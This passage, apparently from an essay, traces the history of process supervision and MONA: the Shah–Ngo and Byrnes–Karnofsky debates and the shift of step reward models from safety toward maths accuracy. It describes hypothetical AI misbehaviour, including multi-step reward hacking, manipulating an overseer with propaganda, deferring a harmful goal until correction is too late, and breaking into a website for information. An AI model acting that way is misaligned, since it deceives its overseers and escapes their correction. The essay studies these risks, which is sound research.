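$$R(s,a,s')=M(s,a)-\gamma\max_{a'}M(s',a')$$

where $s'$ is the next state. With the numbers from the test-writing example and no discounting, honest tests would earn $0.8-0.5=0.3$ and trivial tests $0.7-1.0=-0.3$. Adding the program's score gives totals of 0.8 and 0.7, so ordinary training now favours honest tests. The formula achieves this by subtracting in advance whatever each kind of test would gain the agent later.

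Rohin Shah, later the senior researcher on MONA, replied that there was no reason to make this conversion, because the approval already shows which action is better and the agent would have to work that out again from the converted reward. His main argument was that a slightly wrong reward can make a disastrous plan worthwhile, whereas slightly wrong approval is unlikely to, because the overseer would have to endorse the plan's steps. In a well-known example, an agent playing a boat-racing game steered in circles to collect points, which a person rating its actions would not have approved of.

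Ngo objected that an overseer who approves of whatever helps to gather more berries will approve of gaining power if that helps. Shah answered that a person who saw the agent trying to take over the world for berries would disapprove. This works only if the person recognizes what the agent is doing. Ngo pointed out that such a person could also lower an ordinary reward, but Shah thought people were better at judging actions than at choosing rewards.

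Ngo's strongest argument concerned manipulation. He imagined an agent that writes a bestselling novel one paragraph at a time, while an overseer rates each paragraph before the next is written. The agent plans to fill the novel with pro-AI propaganda. To rate the opening, the overseer has to predict the rest of the book, and a detailed enough prediction will contain the propaganda, which may sway the overseer to rate the opening more highly. A vaguer prediction would avoid this, but Ngo doubted it would be good enough for complicated work. For example, an overseer who cannot foresee the details of a rocket cannot reward an agent for making the right bolts months before they are needed.

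The novel shows that the rule against observing results may not be enough when the overseer is very good at predicting them. It is less convincing as an argument that myopic training makes no difference. An overseer can often judge that a bolt fits a design without imagining the whole launch, and can reject propaganda without being persuaded by it. Ngo thought it possible, though unlikely, that predictions could be detailed enough for engineering but too vague to manipulate anyone.

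Shah and Ngo agreed that myopic training does not necessarily make an agent think myopically. They mainly disagreed about whether people can judge an action without estimating how good its consequences are. Shah thought this plausible if the overseer was more capable than the agent, and was counting on amplification or debate between AI systems to provide such an overseer. Ngo also had such an overseer in mind, but expected useful approval to amount to predicting outcomes, in which case it seemed better to look at the outcomes themselves.

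To keep myopic training competitive, Shah suggested a compromise in which the overseer watches a whole episode and then rates each action. Ngo objected that if a series of actions misleads the overseer about the final result, the overseer will rate them all highly, just as ordinary training would reward them all. The loan experiment later supported this objection, and MONA does not allow the compromise.

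### What Byrnes accepted and what he did not

In 2023 Steven Byrnes examined a version of process-based supervision he had learned about from Holden Karnofsky. After a long exchange with Karnofsky, he concluded that it did not limit how much hidden thinking an AI could do, contrary to his initial assumption. The AI could think unobserved for five hours, as long as it had no contact with the outside world. It would then propose a step, such as sending an email. People would check a random sample of proposals without carrying them out, and training would never pass credit back across a real-world action.

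Byrnes agreed that this solves one problem. An ordinary agent might happen to gain some money or influence, do better because of it, and so learn to seek more. Training that never rewards an action for its real-world results cannot reinforce this behaviour.

He thought a larger problem remained. Raters care about what a proposal will lead to, so a capable AI has to predict those consequences in order to predict its ratings. It may therefore develop goals about the future that usually help it earn good ratings. Training would discourage the AI from sacrificing approval now to achieve those goals later, but an AI that waited for a good opportunity might do this only once, when it was too late to correct. Researchers call it *goal misgeneralization* when a system learns a goal that fits its training but leads to unintended behavior in other situations.

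Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA doesn't guarantee that a model will avoid multi-step hacks. It removes the incentive that reinforcement learning creates for them, but a model may still pursue them for reasons it acquired in some other way. The original proposal had the same gap. Arthur is safe because of how he chooses actions, whereas MONA specifies only how to train an agent, and nobody can yet confirm that the trained agent chooses as Arthur does.

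When the MONA paper appeared, Byrnes asked whether MONA was the idea he had described. Shah said it was, and that he had probably got it from Christiano's posts, from Jonathan Uesato, or from both. He also said that one aim of the paper was to distinguish this idea clearly from other things called process supervision. Byrnes added a note about MONA to his essay that January and added the name to its title in September.

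### The cost of judging in advance

Byrnes also expected the method to make capable AI much less useful. He gave the example of an AI that is designing an aeroplane and proposes asking a supplier how it heat-treats its bolts. This might be the right question, but a reviewer could not tell without knowing the whole project. Because the AI optimizes only for the review, the reviewer has to rate this proposal above thousands of others that sound equally reasonable but achieve nothing. Byrnes thought this could take nearly as much work as redoing the project.

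In a discussion of MONA, Shah was more optimistic, using the example of an AI that books a restaurant table on a website. The overseer can read everything the AI has done so far. If the overseer carelessly approves a click on "Menu", they can see the mistake on the next screen and approve going back and then clicking "Book". The AI would be somewhat inefficient but still useful. For such simple tasks, Shah would also let the overseer see each action's immediate effect before rating it, which slightly relaxes the rule about results.

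This addresses the worry about careless mistakes better than the worry about expertise. Anyone can see that a menu is not a booking form, but recognising that a question about bolts was a waste of time takes expertise few people have. To judge work on the aeroplane, the overseer would need help from other AI systems, so the resources the method requires depend on whether something like amplification works.

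In 2025 Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time and advised developers to improve their monitoring first. They developed it for later systems whose hacks people might be unable to detect. This makes it hard to persuade developers to use MONA, because it nearly always lowers the score they can measure, and they cannot see the benefit of preventing a hack that nobody can detect.

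## How the stated purpose moved from safety to accuracy

Researchers working on process supervision changed what they measured before they changed their stated reasons for using it. The documents therefore only partly support a common account, in which Christiano proposed supervising an AI's actions to make it safe and language-model researchers later adopted the idea to get more maths problems right.

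| Work | Main reason given at the outset | What the researchers measured | Is safety among the reasons? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano's proposal, 2014 | machines with their own goals could shape the future | nothing | yes, it is the purpose |
| Cobbe and colleagues, 2021 | language models fail at maths that takes several steps | right final answers | no |
| Ought, April 2022 | AI should help where outcome data are missing, without gaming measures | nothing | yes, it is half the case |
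| Uesato and colleagues, November 2022 | people need reasoning they can understand, for example in teaching | wrong final answers, and wrong steps behind right ones | yes, as a longer-term benefit |
| Lightman and colleagues, May 2023 | models make logical mistakes and invent facts | right final answers | yes, as an added advantage |
| *Math-Shepherd*, 2023 | human step labels cost too much | right final answers | no |
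| Luo and colleagues, 2024 | human step labels cost too much | right final answers | no |
| Setlur and colleagues, 2024 | step rewards had brought only small gains | right final answers and speed of learning | no |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2025 | right answers can rest on faulty reasoning | first mistakes found, and right final answers | no, though reliability is |
| Farquhar and colleagues, 2025 | agents may learn harmful plans that people cannot detect | the reward agents earned, and how good their work really was | yes, it is the purpose |
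| Heath, 2026 | MONA's approval may be less reliable in practice | how often agents hacked the reward | yes, it is the purpose |

Most of these works are clearly about either safety or accuracy, but the two from November 2022 and May 2023 combine maths scores with an argument about safety.

In 2022, Uesato and colleagues reported errors in a model's reasoning separately from wrong final answers, and gave safety as their reason. Six months later, Lightman and colleagues repeated the safety argument but reported only final answers. They also called it "misaligned behavior" when a model reaches the right answer to a maths problem by wrong reasoning. In that sense, any method that reduces algebra mistakes improves alignment. Christiano's concern in 2014 had been that machines as clever as people might pursue objectives of their own.

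After that, the PRM papers in the table stopped giving safety as a reason at all.

### Who credits whom

Ought gave Christiano and Uesato most of the credit for anything new in its essay, and Uesato commented on a draft. When Uesato and colleagues published their comparison that November, they wrote that the distinction between process and outcome had so far appeared only in blog posts and informal discussion. They cited Ought's essay, amplification and decoupled approval, as well as Cobbe and colleagues, whose method they used to train their outcome reward model.

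Lightman and colleagues cited the essay and the 2022 comparison, but not the work on amplification or the 2014 proposal. The work by Christiano they cited is about training models on human preferences and feedback.

Farquhar and colleagues cited the 2014 proposal as having a similar conceptual target to their own. In a post about the work, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah wrote that their approval signal draws on that proposal. They also cited the two maths papers, but for the practice of rewarding steps.

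The idea also spread through conversation. Byrnes reports in *Thoughts on process-based supervision* that Karnofsky said he got it mainly from Christiano, although Karnofsky cited Ought's essay when writing about it. In *All of HoldenKarnofsky's Comments + Replies*, Karnofsky gives a reason based entirely on safety. In his version, people compare a step with alternatives before anyone knows how it will turn out, so training never rewards the AI for misbehaving, even if it has plenty of room to do so. He warned Byrnes that this was pretty much the whole benefit and that Byrnes might find it disappointing.

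Jonathan Uesato is connected to most of these documents. He commented on Ought's draft, led the 2022 comparison, and discussed the later work with the OpenAI and MONA teams, who thank him in their acknowledgements.

A citation can show that an idea was passed on, but a missing citation is only weak evidence that it wasn't. The 2022 comparison also does not cite the 2014 proposal, even though Uesato and Ramana Kumar had credited that proposal two years earlier in their paper on decoupled approval.

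### One idea or two?

The papers' credits to earlier work suggest a single idea that lost its safety purpose over time. The overlap in researchers also fits this reading. Jan Leike, for example, worked with Christiano on learning from human preferences and on summarizing books, and later co-wrote *Let's Verify Step by Step*.

Alternatively, two lines of work, one aimed at safety and one at accuracy, may have met in 2022. Karl Cobbe and Vineet Kosaraju built the first GSM8K verifiers in 2021 to get more answers right, and both were primary authors on the 2023 paper. They were continuing their own project at least as much as Christiano's.

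Researchers would probably have built step-scoring models for maths even if Christiano had never written about approval-directed agents, because they had also found reasons unrelated to safety for supervising steps. Uesato and colleagues describe neural programmer-interpreters, a 2015 design that learned to imitate every step of a program's execution. This took more supervision than learning from the program's output, but it generalized better. In mid-2022, another team trained a maths verifier to score individual steps, using labels based on whether the intermediate numbers matched. When Uesato and colleagues tried this method, it got 15.9% of final answers wrong, compared with 14.1% for their own process reward model.

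The record fits two lines of research better than a single idea that lost its safety purpose, because the safety work continued after 2023 with MONA and Heath's extension of it. The researchers who began with a safety purpose mostly kept it, while the verifier researchers had started with accuracy. The balance between the two lines changed because papers on maths verifiers multiplied much faster.

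*Let's Verify Step by Step* fits this reading less easily, because it took its method and measure from the accuracy line but relied on the safety line for its claim that process supervision is "inherently safer". A reader who starts from that paper and reads forward will see a safety idea turning into a maths technique, while one who starts from the 2021 verifiers will see a maths technique that was briefly given a safety argument.

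Earlier safety work was also concerned with performance. Christiano argued in 2014 that approval-directed agents could meet the practical demand for goal-directed ones, and he later included needing few extra resources in his test of success. The decoupled approval team likewise wanted algorithms that could solve the same tasks as existing ones with similar resources. Ought went further and made usefulness half of its case. When people asked whether it was working on useful AI or safe AI, it answered that the two were fundamentally tied together for process-based systems. But all of them treated good performance as something a safe method needed to be worth using, whereas a verifier paper could have performance as its whole aim.

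### Why accuracy was easier to study

To measure trace error, Uesato and colleagues had two people read 200 solutions from each of ten systems, or about 4,000 readings. Lightman and colleagues generated 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems, or 930,000 solutions, which a program could grade by their final answers. Human readers could not have graded that many. Much of the experiment's interest was in how the reward models behaved as the number of solutions grew, so a measure that needed human readers would have ruled out its main result.

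Researchers who want to show progress need earlier scores to beat. The 2022 comparison lists a final-answer error rate for all six earlier systems but a trace error rate for only one. Ought had seen a similar problem at DeepMind and OpenAI, which it thought had better infrastructure for training on outcomes than for collecting feedback on process, and a "research aesthetic" that favoured outcome-based training even where it worked worse.

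Uesato and colleagues kept to one dataset because each new one would have meant recruiting and training more annotators. Lightman and colleagues used a model in place of human labellers in their smaller experiments because human labels were expensive. Cost explains the next change, the move to rollout labels, better than it explains the change of purpose. Rollout labels are cheaper, but they need known final answers, so they made the step scores depend on outcomes. A team that cared only about safety would have faced the same costs, but that dependence would have given it a reason to refuse the cheaper labels.

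School maths gives a model very little opportunity to do harm. Byrnes put a case to Karnofsky that shows what a real test would involve. A company asks an AI with internet access to help develop a cheaper laser sensor. The AI breaks into a website, reads a paywalled textbook on cutting manufacturing costs, and uses it to propose an excellent first step. The raters see only the proposal, so they unknowingly reward the break-in. Karnofsky suggested that when people audit a step, the AI should have to generate the alternatives without a browser or other tools. Whether that would work is an empirical question, but GSM8K cannot answer it because its problems can be solved without outside information.

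Researchers who wanted to measure problems such as reward hacking had to build environments where they could occur, whereas a team with a maths verifier could start with a downloaded set of problems. Farquhar and colleagues say they "jumped through a lot of hoops" to make reward hacking appear in simple training and to make it easy to observe.

Researchers in 2022 could have chosen a subject other than maths. The closest earlier comparison that Uesato and colleagues found was WebGPT, an OpenAI system that answered questions by browsing the web, so each step was a kind of action. Its developers trained it either to imitate people's browsing or to produce answers that people rated highly. They could also have tested whether the kind of feedback affected how the system behaved while finding an answer, but they compared its answers. The choice of subject therefore can't be the whole explanation.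 Checkable answers and existing benchmarks seem to have mattered more, because they made accuracy the natural result to report, even for researchers with a safety argument in mind.

As a result, the field developed process supervision mainly on problems with known answers, where the rule of thumb in the 2022 comparison favours outcome supervision. Ought had recommended process supervision for forecasting, policy and other work where nobody can measure the outcome.

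### Did accuracy carry safety into use?

Ought hoped in 2022 that impressive results from process-based feedback would shift researchers' tastes and their institutions' know-how. A year later, Lightman and colleagues reported that kind of result, a negative alignment tax, meaning that the safer method also performed better. If developers adopt a safer method for its performance, it does not matter much whether they care about safety.

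Part of this came true. Many teams learned to build step scorers, and by 2025 step-level rewards were an ordinary tool that the MONA team could build on. Safety arguments alone probably would not have led anyone to create and publish 800,000 step labels.

But the hope depends on developers adopting the method that makes systems safer, and they mostly adopted a different one. *Math-Shepherd* and OmegaPRM trained their step scorers on rollout labels, which Farquhar and colleagues rule out as a source of approval. Researchers still called these scorers process reward models.

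It is therefore fair to say that the name survived without the safety property, but this criticism applies to some teams more than others. The 2022 team largely kept the property because it trained each step as its own episode. The 2023 team never trained a solver on its PRM's scores, so the criticism doesn't apply to it. Later teams lost the property, but this mattered little for their goal of solving maths problems. The name does more harm when a developer uses rollout labels to train an agent that can affect how people measure its work, and assumes that the 2022 safety argument still applies.

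Accuracy is also an unreliable reason for keeping a safe method. DeepSeek dropped step rewards for reasoning when they no longer seemed worth the computation, as a developer interested only in performance should. Byrnes thought in 2023 that the alignment tax might be "zero or negative right now", because AI systems were not yet very good at figuring things out or learning from their mistakes. He expected it to become very high for systems that were. If he is right, the favourable result of 2023 came when developers least needed the protection, and the safe method will reduce performance once they do need it.
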